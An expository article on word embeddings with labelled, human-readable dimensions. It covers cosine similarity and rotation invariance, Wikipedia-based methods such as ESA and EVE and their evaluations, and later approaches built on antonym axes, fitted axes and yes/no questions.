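# Interpretable word embeddings with labelled dimensions: explaining a category by its most informative features

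## Word vectors, labelled dimensions and category means

A word embedding maps each word to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Search engines, translation programs and language models use these vectors because words with related meanings tend to get similar ones, which a computer can compare. Each position in the list is called a dimension. In most embeddings, nobody can say what a single dimension stands for. A smaller group of embeddings has labelled dimensions, also called features. Each label names what a high value on that dimension means, so a person can read the vector as a description of the word.

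Labelled dimensions make it simple to explain a group of words by averaging their vectors and listing the names of the dimensions with the highest values. *EVE* (Qureshi and Greene, 2017) describes this procedure for an embedding whose dimensions are the titles of Wikipedia articles and categories.

### Three words in three dimensions

The plainest way to make a word vector is to count. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words occur close to certain others. For three words and three neighbours the counts are these:

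| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |

The vector for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2). To compare two vectors, multiply them position by position and add up the products. The result is the dot product:

$$u \cdot v = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d$$

The dot product of "cherry" and "information" is 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716. "Strawberry" has the counts (60, 0, 0) in the same three dimensions, and its dot product with "cherry" is only 26,520. By this measure, "cherry" is closer to "information" than to "strawberry", even though "cherry" and "information" have little in common. This happens because frequent words have large counts across the dimensions, which inflate the sum.

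Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing by the length of each vector, where the length $|v|$ is the square root of $v \cdot v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The value runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. "Cherry" and "information" now score .018, "digital" and "information" .996, and "cherry" and "strawberry" above .999. The same calculation works for neural models that turn a whole sentence or document into one vector (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*).

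In practice, a count vector has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000. Most words never occur near most others, so almost all of the entries are zero, and the vector is called sparse. A dense vector is much shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers. Almost none of these are zero, and some are negative, unlike counts. Programs such as word2vec learn dense vectors from running text. Jurafsky and Martin report that dense vectors work better than sparse count vectors in every language-processing task, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. One likely reason is that a classifier has far fewer weights to learn when its input is 300 numbers rather than 50,000. Another is that a count vector records "car" and "automobile" in separate dimensions, as if the two words were unrelated.

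Unlike the dimensions of a count vector, those of a dense vector have no labels. The number under "pie" in a count vector is how often a word appears near "pie", but the 57th number in a word2vec vector has no such definition. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, point out that methods which convert dense vectors into longer, sparse ones still leave the new dimensions unlabelled. Labelled dimensions don't have to be counts. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, use yes/no questions as dimensions. The sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health" becomes (1, 0, 1) on three questions: whether it is about health, whether it is about politics, and whether it describes research.

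### Why the axes of a dense embedding have no fixed meaning

For dense embeddings trained by the standard methods, there is a short argument that the dimensions do not have undiscovered meanings.

Skip-gram, one of the two methods in word2vec, starts with random vectors, two for each word: one for the word itself ($w$) and one for its role as a neighbour of other words ($c$). Suppose the text contains "apricot jam". Training then raises the dot product between the word vector of "apricot" and the neighbour vector of "jam", and lowers the dot product between "apricot" and a few words drawn at random, "Tolstoy" for instance. The quantity that training minimises is

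$$L = -\Big[\log \sigma(c_{\text{pos}} \cdot w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-c_{\text{neg}_i} \cdot w)\Big]$$

where $c_{\text{pos}}$ belongs to the real neighbour, the $c_{\text{neg}_i}$ belong to the $k$ random words, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vectors enter this formula only through dot products.

Now rotate every vector in the model by the same amount. A rotation is multiplication by a matrix $Q$ with the property that $Q^{\top}Q = I$, the identity matrix, which changes nothing. (Mirror images have the property too, and the argument covers them.) Then

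$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u^{\top}Q^{\top}Qv = u^{\top}v = u \cdot v$$

Rotating the embedding leaves every dot product unchanged, along with the lengths and cosines, which depend only on dot products. The rotated embedding has the same training loss as the original and gives the same similarities, but every number in it may be different. If dimension 57 happened to track food in the original, the rotated copy may spread that information across all the dimensions.

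Rotating the axes of the count vectors can remove the dimensions' labels without changing the dot products. If the "data" and "computer" axes are rotated by 45 degrees and "pie" is left alone, "digital" changes from (5, 1683, 1670) to about (5, 2371, −9), and "information" from (5, 3982, 3325) to about (5, 5167, −465). Their dot product is still 12,254,481, but the second number is now a blend of "data" and "computer", and the third is a scaled difference between the two, for which English has no word. One could object to this rotation because the new values are no longer counts. That objection doesn't apply to a trained embedding, because no definition singled out its original axes.

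*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) shows that if two training runs produce nearly the same cosines, then, under a mild technical condition, one set of vectors is nearly a rotation of the other. Zobnin trained fastText twice on the Russian Wikipedia and collected, for each dimension, the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. The leading dimensions of the two runs shared far more of these words after he rotated both models to a standard orientation than before. Without this rotation, a label written for dimension 57 of the first run would have been useless for dimension 57 of the second.

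Rotation is not the only change to the word vectors that leaves the training objective unaffected. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, observe that the training objectives of word2vec and GloVe, another widely used program, depend only on the product of the matrix of neighbour vectors with the matrix of word vectors. One can therefore stretch or shear the word vectors with any invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the neighbour vectors without changing the product. Stretching and shearing change the cosines between words, so even the similarities depend partly on which of the equally good solutions the program reached. Carrington and colleagues also list constraints that would leave a single solution. Those constraints make the axes unique, but that does not make them meaningful. For example, a rule that puts the axes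 in descending order of size gives everyone the same first axis but does not supply a label for it.

Could one search through the rotations for the orientation that is easiest to read? Zobnin tried this too. He scored dimension $k$ of an embedding $W$, with one row $W_i$ for each word and all rows of length 1, by

$$\text{interp}_k(W) = \sum_{i,j} W_{ik}\,W_{jk}\,(W_i \cdot W_j)$$

which is high when similar words have similar values in that dimension. In matrix form the score is the $k$-th diagonal entry of $W^{\top}WW^{\top}W$. The total over all dimensions is the sum of the diagonal, or trace, and a rotation never changes a trace. So a rotation can only move interpretability, on this measure, from some dimensions to others. Moving it is still useful. Zobnin's standard orientation puts as much as possible into the first few axes, and in a Russian fastText model one of these gathered names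 and surnames, another foreign words. The theorem is also only as strong as the measure. Şenel and colleagues object that a score calculated from the embedding itself need not agree with what people find interpretable, and nothing in Zobnin's proof rules out that some rotation would give people more axes they can name.

This argument assumes that training depends only on dot products. Adding a penalty on vector length doesn't affect it, since rotation preserves length, but requiring every entry to be non-negative does, since most rotations would violate that requirement. Labels must be justified by a constraint of this kind, by a definition of each dimension given in advance, or by evidence gathered about the dimensions after training.

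### Categories and their means

A category here is a set of items that people group together, such as Italian dishes, birds or cities in Spain. Şenel and colleagues assembled 110 categories containing more than 6,500 words, and they stress that the notion is loose. People can group things by kind, by part and whole, or by a single physical property, such as the colour shared by the sun, lemons and honey.

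The category mean is the vector that results from averaging the members' vectors dimension by dimension. For a category $C$ with $|C|$ members, its value in dimension $k$ is

$$m_k(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} x_{ik}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the value of member $i$ in dimension $k$. The mean of "cherry" and "strawberry" in the table's three dimensions is (251, 4, 1), and its highest dimension is "pie". Most of the 251 comes from "cherry", simply because Wikipedia mentions cherries near pies more often; dividing each vector by its length before averaging would give both fruits an equal say. The mean is also a different thing from the vector of the category's name. The average of "Barcelona", "Mumbai" and "Wuhan" draws on how people write about those cities, while the vector for "city" draws on how they use the word "city".

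Averaging word vectors doesn't require labelled dimensions. If all the vectors are rotated, the mean rotates with them and its distances to everything else stay the same. Psychologists and computer scientists therefore use means of dense vectors freely. *Centroid analysis* estimates how people represent a concept by averaging the vectors of the words they give in response to it. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) took 962 concepts in 23 categories, left out one concept at a time, and assigned it to the category with the nearest mean. This procedure can place a new item in a category, but explaining what the category's members have in common requires named dimensions.

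A mean also discards information, even when the dimensions are labelled. A mean of 0.5 may come from a category whose members all score 0.5, or from one in which half score 1 and the rest 0. With yes/no dimensions, the mean is at least easy to interpret, since it equals the share of members for which the answer is yes. To measure how much a person must read to interpret a cluster of texts, Oda and colleagues count only the questions with a yes for every text in the cluster, which are the dimensions with a mean of exactly 1. This rule is strict, because a single no excludes a question that fits all the other texts.

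### What a list of labels might describe

Given a set of items, the task is to return a short ranked list of labels that shows a reader what the set contains. The labels are ranked by a score called informativeness, which different methods define differently. When Qureshi and Greene applied EVE to a set of British cities, the top three labels were "articles including recorded pronunciations (uk english)", "county towns in england" and "metropolitan boroughs".

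The list correctly describes the labelled vectors, since the British cities do have a high average in the dimension for recorded pronunciations, and anyone with the vectors can recompute it. It starts badly as a description of British cities, because whether an article has a sound clip attached is a fact about Wikipedia. Someone might also want to use the labelled vectors as a readable stand-in for a second model, such as a dense embedding that also places these cities close together. The list would then have to be faithful, meaning that it names what the second model's representation or output depends on. Averaging the labelled vectors doesn't show whether it does.

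A closely related dispute arose over Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions. The interventional version breaks the statistical links between inputs, so it gives no credit to a feature the model ignores. The observational version keeps those links, so it can also credit features correlated with those the model uses. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index some of the credit.

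Chen and colleagues argue that whether this is good or bad depends on the question. For a model that predicted loan defaults, they took each applicant's top-ranked features and set them to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant. They also simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. There the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, so it would be more useful to a biologist, who cares about the genes rather than the particular model.

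Labels are also correlated, often strongly. Dishes with a high value for "pasta" tend to have a high value for "italian cuisine", and a second model might group the dishes by either label or by the Italian spelling of their names. A list drawn from the labelled vectors would look the same in each case. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which describes a method for estimating feature importance without access to the model, states that an explanation true to the model is unavailable without that access. EVE's vectors come only from Wikipedia's links and categories, so its list for the British cities is not evidence of how word2vec represents them until someone examines word2vec as well.

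## Building vectors whose dimensions are Wikipedia titles

One way to get labelled dimensions is to define them all before computing any vectors. Encyclopedias suit this because each article has a title that people understand and text whose words a program can count. Gabrilovich and Markovitch used this approach in their 2007 paper, *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis*. Their method, Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA), gives a word or text one number for each Wikipedia article, measuring how closely it resembles that article. EVE, which appeared ten years later, takes its numbers from Wikipedia's links and categories instead of the articles' wording.

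### Explicit Semantic Analysis

The calculation starts from a table of words and articles. Gabrilovich and Markovitch (2014), in *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing*, give word $i$ this weight in article $j$:

$$T_{ij} = (1 + \log n_{ij}) \cdot \log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the article, $N$ is the number of articles, and $N_i$ is the number of articles that contain the word. If the word doesn't occur in the article, the weight is 0. This is a form of tf-idf, a standard weighting that favours words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs in 1,000 of 171,332 articles gets a weight of 5.14 in an article where it occurs once and 17.0 where it occurs ten times. A word that occurs in every article always gets a weight of 0, because log 1 is 0.

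The weights then need scaling, or long articles would match everything. Gabrilovich and Markovitch probably divide each article's weights by the length of that article's vector. They write that they normalise each row of the table, which would mean each word's weights, but they say the aim is to cancel differences in article length, and the sum in their formula runs over words.

Now put the scaled weights into a matrix $A$ with one row per article and one column per word, and let $x$ hold the word counts of a text, divided by the number of words in it. The ESA vector of the text is

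$$v = Ax, \qquad v_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\,x_i$$

For a single word, the product is one column of $A$, and for a longer text it is the average of the columns of its words. Each $v_j$ is the dot product of the text with article $j$. Since every row of $A$ has length 1, ranking the dimensions of a text also ranks the articles by their cosine similarity to it. (Rahutomo and Aritsugi (2014), in *Econo-ESA in semantic text similarity*, write the product with $A$ transposed, but the sizes they state fit only the version above.) Other measures of association could fill the matrix, but *Assessing Wikipedia-Based Cross-Language Retrieval Models* (2014) cites a comparison in which the tf-idf columns worked best.

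The matrix form also shows why ESA can match texts that have no word in common. The dot product of two ESA vectors is

$$(Ax)\cdot(Ay) = x^{\top}(A^{\top}A)\,y$$

The matrix in the middle, $A^{\top}A$, records for every pair of words the extent to which they occur in the same articles. A query about Estonia's economy can therefore match a report about the trade ministry in Tallinn. If the matrix were the identity, the result would be the plain dot product of the word counts, which is zero for texts without shared words. As with the count vectors, a rotation would preserve these dot products but not the labels, which depend on each row of $A$ belonging to a particular article.

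Averaging also disambiguates some words. Gabrilovich and Markovitch give the example "I purchased a mouse and a screen". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "mouse" has the value 0.6 for the article on the rodent and 0.5 for the one on the computer device, while "screen" has 0.6 for "Window screen" and 0.4 for the computer device. The averages are 0.3 for the rodent, 0.3 for the window screen and 0.45 for the device, so the device has the highest value even though it was not the highest dimension of either word.

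Egozi, Markovitch and Gabrilovich print some real vectors in *Concept-Based Information Retrieval using Explicit Semantic Analysis*. The highest dimensions for "investor" are "Investment", "Angel investor" and "Stock trader", and "Ponzi scheme" is tenth. For the headline "New Jaguar model unveiled by firm", nearly all of the top ten concern the car maker and none concerns the animal, even though no word in the headline refers unambiguously to cars. "Nissan Micra" is eighth, because one version of the Micra imitated a Jaguar. A high value for a title means that the text shares distinctive words with that article, not necessarily that the text is about the article's subject.

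Egozi and colleagues built a search engine directly on these dimensions, but it performed poorly because the dimensions were noisy. It improved after they added a step to select the useful ones. They also split long documents into passages, because averaging over a whole document can push the dimensions of one short relevant passage below the cut-off. Averaging over a category can do the same to the dimensions of a minority of its members.

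The choice of articles affects the labels too. Gabrilovich and Markovitch started with the 910,989 articles in a November 2005 copy of Wikipedia and dropped pages about dates, pages that only list the meanings of an ambiguous term, and articles with fewer than 100 substantial words or fewer than five links. This left 171,332 dimensions. They also set weak associations to zero, which reduced the number of articles with non-zero weights for the word "link" from 106,988 to 838.

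They tested ESA on 353 pairs of nouns, each rated for relatedness by 13 to 16 people. ESA's cosines had a correlation of 0.75 with the average ratings, against 0.56 for the best earlier method. On pairs of short news documents, the correlation was 0.72, against 0.60. When they replaced Wikipedia with the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites sorted into nested categories, the correlation for words fell to 0.65. They suggested two reasons for the drop. Web pages contain noise, and dimensions should be as independent of one another as possible, which nested categories are not.

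Good similarity scores don't require a careful choice of articles, however. Rahutomo and Aritsugi cite an experiment on the same news documents in which the correlation was 0.784 with 10,000 random Wikipedia articles and 0.781 with 200,000. Researchers have since disputed whether ESA's performance depends at all on what its labels mean. The choice of articles matters more when the labels serve as a description. With 10,000 random articles, the list for "investor" would probably lose most of the titles that make it readable.

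### An EVE vector, step by step

Qureshi and Greene first map a word to the Wikipedia article with that title. If no title matches exactly, they use the best matches from a text search, weighted by relevance. With an exact match, the vector describes one article and hence one sense of the word, whereas ESA's vector for "mouse" covers both the rodent and the device. Qureshi and Greene called EVE a word embedding in the 2017 version of their paper. In the journal version, published online in 2018, they call it a vector embedding and refer to vectors for concepts, which is closer to what the procedure produces.

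Half of the vector consists of article dimensions. For each other article $j$, one adds up the links in both directions between it and the chosen article:

$$a_j = \text{in}_j + \text{out}_j$$

The chosen article also gets its own dimension, the self-link, whose value is twice the largest $a_j$. The last step for this half is to divide every value by the maximum, which is always the self-link. Suppose the article receives three links from another article and links back to it once, and no other article has a higher sum. The sum is 4, the self-link is 8, and the scaled values are 0.5 and 1. The most strongly linked neighbour always gets 0.5, whether it shares 4 links with the article or 40. Articles with no links to or from the chosen article get 0, so most of the entries are zero.

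EVE counts every link, but link counts are crude evidence of meaning. Gabrilovich and Markovitch note that the article on the United States links to "High school" and "Literacy rate" merely because those articles exist. They tried adding link information to ESA, but it hardly improved the relatedness scores. For other uses, they proposed accepting a linked article only if it is much more general than the article linking to it, judged by the number of links pointing to each.

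The category dimensions need a different calculation because categories form their own network. Qureshi and Greene give the article a score of 1 and divide it equally among the article's categories. Each category keeps half of what it receives and passes the other half to its neighbours, the broader categories above it and the narrower ones below it. The score then continues in the same direction, up or down, until it reaches a set number of hops. A category with nowhere to pass its score keeps all of it.

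Their example of an article is "Espresso", which belongs to "Coffee drinks" and "Italian cuisine", among other categories. Suppose it belonged only to these two, and "Italian cuisine" had only four neighbours: "Italian culture" and "Cuisine by nationality" above it, and "Italian desserts" and "Pizza" below. "Italian cuisine" would receive 1/2 and keep 1/4. If it divided the rest equally, each neighbour would receive 1/16. So the vector for espresso has a positive value for "Pizza". This means that the category "Pizza" is close to the article in Wikipedia's network, not that espresso is a kind of pizza or that Wikipedia files it under "Pizza".

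Because of the equal split, an article in two categories gives each of them 1/2, while an article in twenty gives each 1/20. Two items that both fully belong to a category can therefore have very different values for it, and well-documented items will have the lower ones because they tend to be in many categories. Qureshi and Greene leave the effect of an item's popularity to future work, noting that a country may have many more non-zero dimensions than a dish.

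The last step joins the two halves. With $a$ for the article scores and $c$ for the category scores,

$$\text{Vector} = \text{norm}\big(\langle\, b_{\text{art}}\cdot\text{norm}(a),\;\; b_{\text{cat}}\cdot\text{norm}(c) \,\rangle\big)$$

The weights $b_{\text{art}}$ and $b_{\text{cat}}$ set the importance of links and categories. The outer normalisation makes the entries of the whole vector add up to 1. Qureshi and Greene call the result a unit-length vector, but its Euclidean length, which the cosine uses, is generally not 1. For example, the entries of (0.5, 0.5) add up to 1, but its length is 0.71. The choice between the two normalisations does not affect cosines, but it does change category means. Normalising by the sum is more convenient for these means because every member then distributes the same total over the labels. The mean also adds up to 1, and its value for a label is the share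 of the members' total score that falls on that label. An article usually has far more links than categories, so the link half spreads over many more dimensions, which may be why most of the top labels in EVE's explanations are category names.

In their tests, Qureshi and Greene set both weights to 0.5, and also the probability of jumping from a category to its neighbours, a value they describe as arbitrary. They don't state the limit on hops, which matters because it determines how many categories an item reaches. An illustration in the paper uses a limit of two, but anyone repeating the tests would have to guess. They removed four administrative categories, such as "hidden categories" and "articles created via the article wizard", much as a search engine drops the word "the". They did not remove "articles including recorded pronunciations (uk english)", which headed the list for British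 cities.

### The 2017 tests

For the evaluation, Qureshi and Greene assembled seven topic types: animal classes, countries by continent, cuisines, European cities, film genres, music genres and Nobel laureates. Each type has five or six groups of about 20 items. The cuisines, for example, are Italian, Mexican, Pakistani, Swedish and Vietnamese, and the Italian group includes agnolotti and pizza. The researchers compared their method with GloVe and with two variants each of word2vec and fastText (skip-gram and CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours). These models all produced vectors of 100 numbers.

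In the intruder task, a program receives four items from one group and one from another group of the same type, such as London, Birmingham, Manchester, Liverpool and Berlin. It adds up each item's cosine similarity to the other four and names the item with the lowest total as the intruder. Qureshi and Greene ran every possible combination. A type with five groups of 20 items gives 5 × 4,845 × 80 = 1,938,000 queries, and the seven types together give 13,532,280. These queries overlap heavily because they draw on only about 700 items, so the reported p-values, all below $10^{-157}$, are weak evidence of how EVE would do on other groups.

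The clustering task measures how well the vectors keep the groups apart. It uses two quantities. The within-cluster distance adds up the squared distances from each item to the centre of its own group, so a lower value means tighter groups. The between-cluster distance adds up the squared distances from the group centres to the centre of all items, counting each group by its size, so a higher value means better separation. The paper's text has both directions the wrong way round, though its formulas and its discussion of the results follow the correct ones. EVE had the tightest groups on average (3.16, against 6.16 for the best competitor), but three competitors separated the groups better (up to 5.02, against 2.88 for EVE). The Caliński–Harabasz or CH index combines the two:

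$$CH = \frac{\text{between}/(k-1)}{\text{within}/(n-k)}$$

for $n$ items in $k$ groups. Higher is better. As a ratio, it is also safer for comparing embeddings whose distances have different scales.

In the ranking task, the query is the name of a group, such as "Nobel laureates in Physics", and the program sorts all the laureates by similarity to it. Precision at 20 is the share of correct items among the first 20. Average precision is higher when the correct items appear earlier in the list.

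| Task | Measure | EVE | Best competitor on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | accuracy | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Clustering | CH index | 23.72 | 13.22 |
| Ranking | precision at 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Ranking | average precision | 0.90 | 0.54 |

FastText skip-gram is the best competitor in every row, with word2vec's CBOW variant close behind on the CH index at 13.10. Results varied a good deal around these averages. On cuisines, EVE's CH index was 54.18 and the best competitor's was 16.00. On European cities, EVE lost all three tasks. FastText skip-gram found 99% of the intruders against EVE's 94%, and word2vec reached a CH index of 48.57 against EVE's 29.08. EVE also found slightly fewer intruders among the countries (75% against 79%).

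### Test groups that are also dimensions

These results favour EVE less than they seem to, because many of the test groups are also EVE dimensions. "Italian cuisine", "Nobel laureates in Chemistry" and several others are both test groups and Wikipedia categories. For the query "Nobel laureates in Chemistry", EVE ranked the chemist Kurt Alder first, and the dimension that contributed most was "nobel laureates in chemistry". EVE's average precision on the Nobel laureates was 1.00 after rounding. Its first error, at rank 20, was Linus Pauling, whom the test data listed under the Peace Prize. Pauling won both prizes, and Wikipedia's categories record both. Qureshi and Greene reasonably present this as a case in which the explanation exposed a flaw in the test data, but it also shows that the task is close to looking up the answer.

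The competitors had no such record. They learned from article titles, alternative titles, category names and article abstracts, with each entry treated as a separate document. Their training text included the phrase "Nobel laureates in Chemistry", but only an abstract could connect it to Alder. These programs normally learn from much longer running text, and the scores suggest that they learned little here. They found 23% to 28% of the intruders on the Nobel laureates and 21% to 25% on film genres, while guessing among five items would find 20%.

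European cities may be the exception because the abstract of an article on a city usually names the country, which gives fastText the relevant fact. Wikipedia also files many cities under narrower categories such as "cities in north rhine-westphalia", so the members of the German group share fewer dimensions. This explanation is a conjecture. To test it, along with the larger suspicion about the overlap, one could delete every dimension whose label matches a test group or one of its close neighbours in the category network, then repeat the three tasks. Qureshi and Greene's tables contain results only for the full vectors.

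The scores do show that EVE's arithmetic preserves the classification made by Wikipedia's editors, even after mixing it with link counts and neighbouring categories. This matters if the aim is to describe a group in Wikipedia's terms. It doesn't make EVE a better general embedding than word2vec, and Qureshi and Greene don't claim that EVE is better. They write that they don't expect vectors built on structured data to replace the usual word embeddings. They claim that structured data adds explanations, which the usual embeddings lack, and they suggest hybrids of the two as future work.

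### Later vectors with Wikipedia labels

The same pair built the first application, *Lit@EVE* (Qureshi and Greene, 2017), which recommends novels and authors. It represents each as an EVE vector, finds the candidates most similar to one the user has picked, and shows the labels that contribute most to the match.

EVE cannot describe anything for which Wikipedia has no suitable article. Onoe and Durrett (2020), in *Interpretable Entity Representations through Large-Scale Typing*, get round this by training a language model to predict the categories. They took six million sentences from Wikipedia in which a name links to an article, and used the categories of that article as the correct answers, after splitting complex category names into more general ones and keeping the 60,000 most frequent. Their model reads a name in its sentence and computes

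$$t = \sigma(E\,h)$$

where $h$ is the dense vector that BERT, a language model from 2018, produces for the name and its context, $E$ has one row for each category, and $\sigma$ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Each entry of $t$ is the model's probability that the category applies. If these probabilities are accurate, which Onoe and Durrett assume on the strength of earlier work on similar models, the mean over a group is the expected share of members to which the label applies. That is easier to interpret than EVE's mixture of link counts and divided scores.

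Without any further training for the task, their vectors were better at identifying which Wikipedia entry a name refers to than vectors taken directly from BERT and from ELMo, an earlier language model. The labels also make it possible to correct errors by hand. The model confused Spain's women's and men's tennis teams, and Onoe and Durrett show how a person could write a rule that sets "women's" to 1 and "davis cup teams" to 0 if the text mentions the Fed Cup, the women's competition. But the 60,000 labels are not fully independent because, as Onoe and Durrett note, all the values before the final squeeze are combinations of the much smaller set of numbers in $h$. Keeping just a tenth of the labels, chosen for the task, reduced performance only slightly.

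Neither EVE nor Onoe and Durrett's model can translate the vectors of an existing embedding into labels. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, do this by embedding the labels themselves. Markovitch is also one of the two inventors of ESA, and the new method has the same shape. Take any model that turns text into vectors, feed it the names of Wikipedia categories, and call the resulting vectors $\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_n$. A text with the dense vector $l$ then gets the labelled vector

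$$\langle \cos(l, \hat{c}_1), \dots, \cos(l, \hat{c}_n) \rangle$$

If all vectors have length 1, this is a matrix product $Ml$. The rows of $M$ are the embedded names, whereas in ESA they are articles. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the top labels were "viruses", "disease outbreaks" and "virus taxonomy".

The method also adapts its labels to the texts at hand. It starts with 37 very broad categories. At each step, it averages the labelled vectors of a sample of texts, finds the category with the highest mean, and adds the best of that category's subcategories. It stops when it has enough dimensions, 768 in the experiments.

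To measure how much information the labelled vectors preserved from the original dense ones, Simhi and Markovitch trained a classifier on each and counted how often the two chose the same topic for a text. With classifiers that assign a text the most common topic among its five nearest neighbours, agreement ranged from 75% to 98% over seven datasets. They noted, however, that high agreement doesn't show that the labels are meaningful. If each dense dimension were labelled with a random English word, the two classifiers would agree perfectly because only the names would have changed, but the labels would be useless, even though people could read them.

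So they gave three graduate students only the top three labels of each text and asked them to choose between two topics. A classifier trained on the dense vectors had misclassified half of the texts, or slightly fewer in one dataset, so students who simply worked out the true topic would have agreed with it only about half of the time. Their majority vote agreed with the classifier on 85% and 80% of the texts in two news datasets, and on 65% in both a medical dataset and a dataset of Yahoo questions. The samples were small. For the Yahoo questions, 65% means 13 texts out of 20, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

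## Defining dimensions by opposites, chosen concepts or yes/no questions

Wikipedia's editors chose EVE's labels for their own purposes, and some, such as the one for recorded pronunciations, carry little information about the things they label. A researcher can instead decide what each dimension should mean and compute a value on it for every word or text. The dimensions may be scales between opposites or concepts from a thesaurus. More recent methods use yes/no questions that a language model answers.

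### Axes between opposites

Psychologists measure what a word connotes by asking people to place it on a seven-step scale between two opposites, such as rivalry and friendship. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, added scales of this kind to embeddings that others had already trained. The axis for a pair of opposites is the difference between their word vectors, for example $d_1 = w_{\text{hot}} - w_{\text{cold}}$. With $N$ pairs, the axes form the rows of a matrix $D$. A word with the old vector $w$ then gets the new vector $e$:

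$$D^{\top}e = w, \qquad e = (D^{\top})^{+}\,w$$

The entries of $e$ are the amounts of each axis that add up to $w$. The superscript $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix is not square. If there are more axes than original dimensions, many combinations of axes add up to $w$, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the shortest $e$. If there are fewer, it gives the combination closest to $w$.

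These amounts differ from the word's dot products with each axis. Suppose the "hot" axis is (1, 0), the "soft" axis is (0.6, 0.8), and a word has the vector (1, 0.8). Its dot product with the "hot" axis is 1, but its POLAR value on that axis is 0.4, because 0.4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0.8). Without the "soft" axis, the value for "hot" would be 1. So a word's position between cold and hot depends on which other pairs are in the set.

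Mathew and colleagues took 1,468 antonym pairs from two published collections. They also tried smaller sets, chosen in three ways. One was random. Another kept the axes on which the vocabulary varies most. The last started with the most variable axis and kept adding the axis $x$ with the lowest average dot product with the set $O$ of axes already chosen:

$$\arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} o \cdot x$$

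The aim was to choose axes at right angles to one another. The printed formula doesn't quite do this, because it ranks an axis pointing the opposite way, which has a negative dot product, above one at a right angle. Taking the absolute values of the dot products would fix this. In the experiments, the two informed methods did better than random choice only for small sets of axes, and about 400 axes were enough to match the original embeddings on most tasks. Sets of about 300 axes were unusable because the original vectors had 300 dimensions, and the inverse magnifies tiny differences when the number of axes is close to the number of dimensions.

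With all the pairs, the loss in quality was modest. On analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what?", accuracy fell from 0.740 to 0.704 for word2vec and from 0.751 to 0.727 for GloVe. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell on eight of nine test sets for word2vec but rose on seven of nine for GloVe. Agreement can rise or fall because this change of axes, unlike a rotation, alters the cosines.

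The labels vary in quality. For "star", the five strongest axes include "actor–cameraman" and "darken–twinkle", which cover two senses of the word. For "apple", they include "apple–orange", which is not really a pair of opposites, and "mobile–stationary", presumably because of the company Apple.

To see whether people would choose the same axes, Mathew and colleagues showed three annotators ten axes for each of 100 random words. Five were the word's strongest axes in POLAR, and five came from the weaker half of the ranking. Each annotator picked the five that best characterised the word. The annotators' favourite axis was among POLAR's five for 88% of the words, against 50% by chance. All five matched for only 9% of the words, but the annotators agreed with one another on just 2.4 axes on average. Because the alternatives all came from the weaker half, the test doesn't show whether the strongest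 axes fit better than the several hundred ranked in between.

### When seed words mislead

The usual way to draw a single axis is to average the differences between a few pairs of seed words. For danger, the seeds might be "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at one end and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at the other. A word's rating is its projection onto the axis. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, show that this method can make large errors. Out of 13 animals, people ranked the ant second smallest, but the seed axis ranked it third largest, just below the whale and the mammoth. The axis also greatly overestimated the mammoth's size, perhaps because "mammoth" is also an adjective for anything huge. Out of 21 items of clothing, people ranked tights sixth from the bottom for the wealth they suggest, but the seed axis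 ranked them sixteenth from the bottom.

One might drop the seeds and fit an axis directly to human ratings. With axis $f$, word vectors $w_i$, ratings $y_i$ and constants $c$ and $b$ that adjust the scale, the error to minimise is

$$J_f = \sum_i (w_i \cdot f - c\,y_i - b)^2$$

This fails too. Most of the categories had about 50 rated words, while a GloVe axis has 300 adjustable numbers, so some axis will match any ratings at all. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words, and the fit was still perfect. They therefore added a penalty for straying from the seed axis $d$:

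$$J = \alpha J_f + (1-\alpha)\,\big(1 - \cos(d, f)\big)$$

Their best version also treats the seed words as rated words with extreme ratings. They tested it on words left out of the fitting and measured how often it put two words in the right order. With GloVe vectors, the seed axes ordered the words correctly 64% of the time, the axes fitted to ratings alone 54%, and the combined axes 80%.

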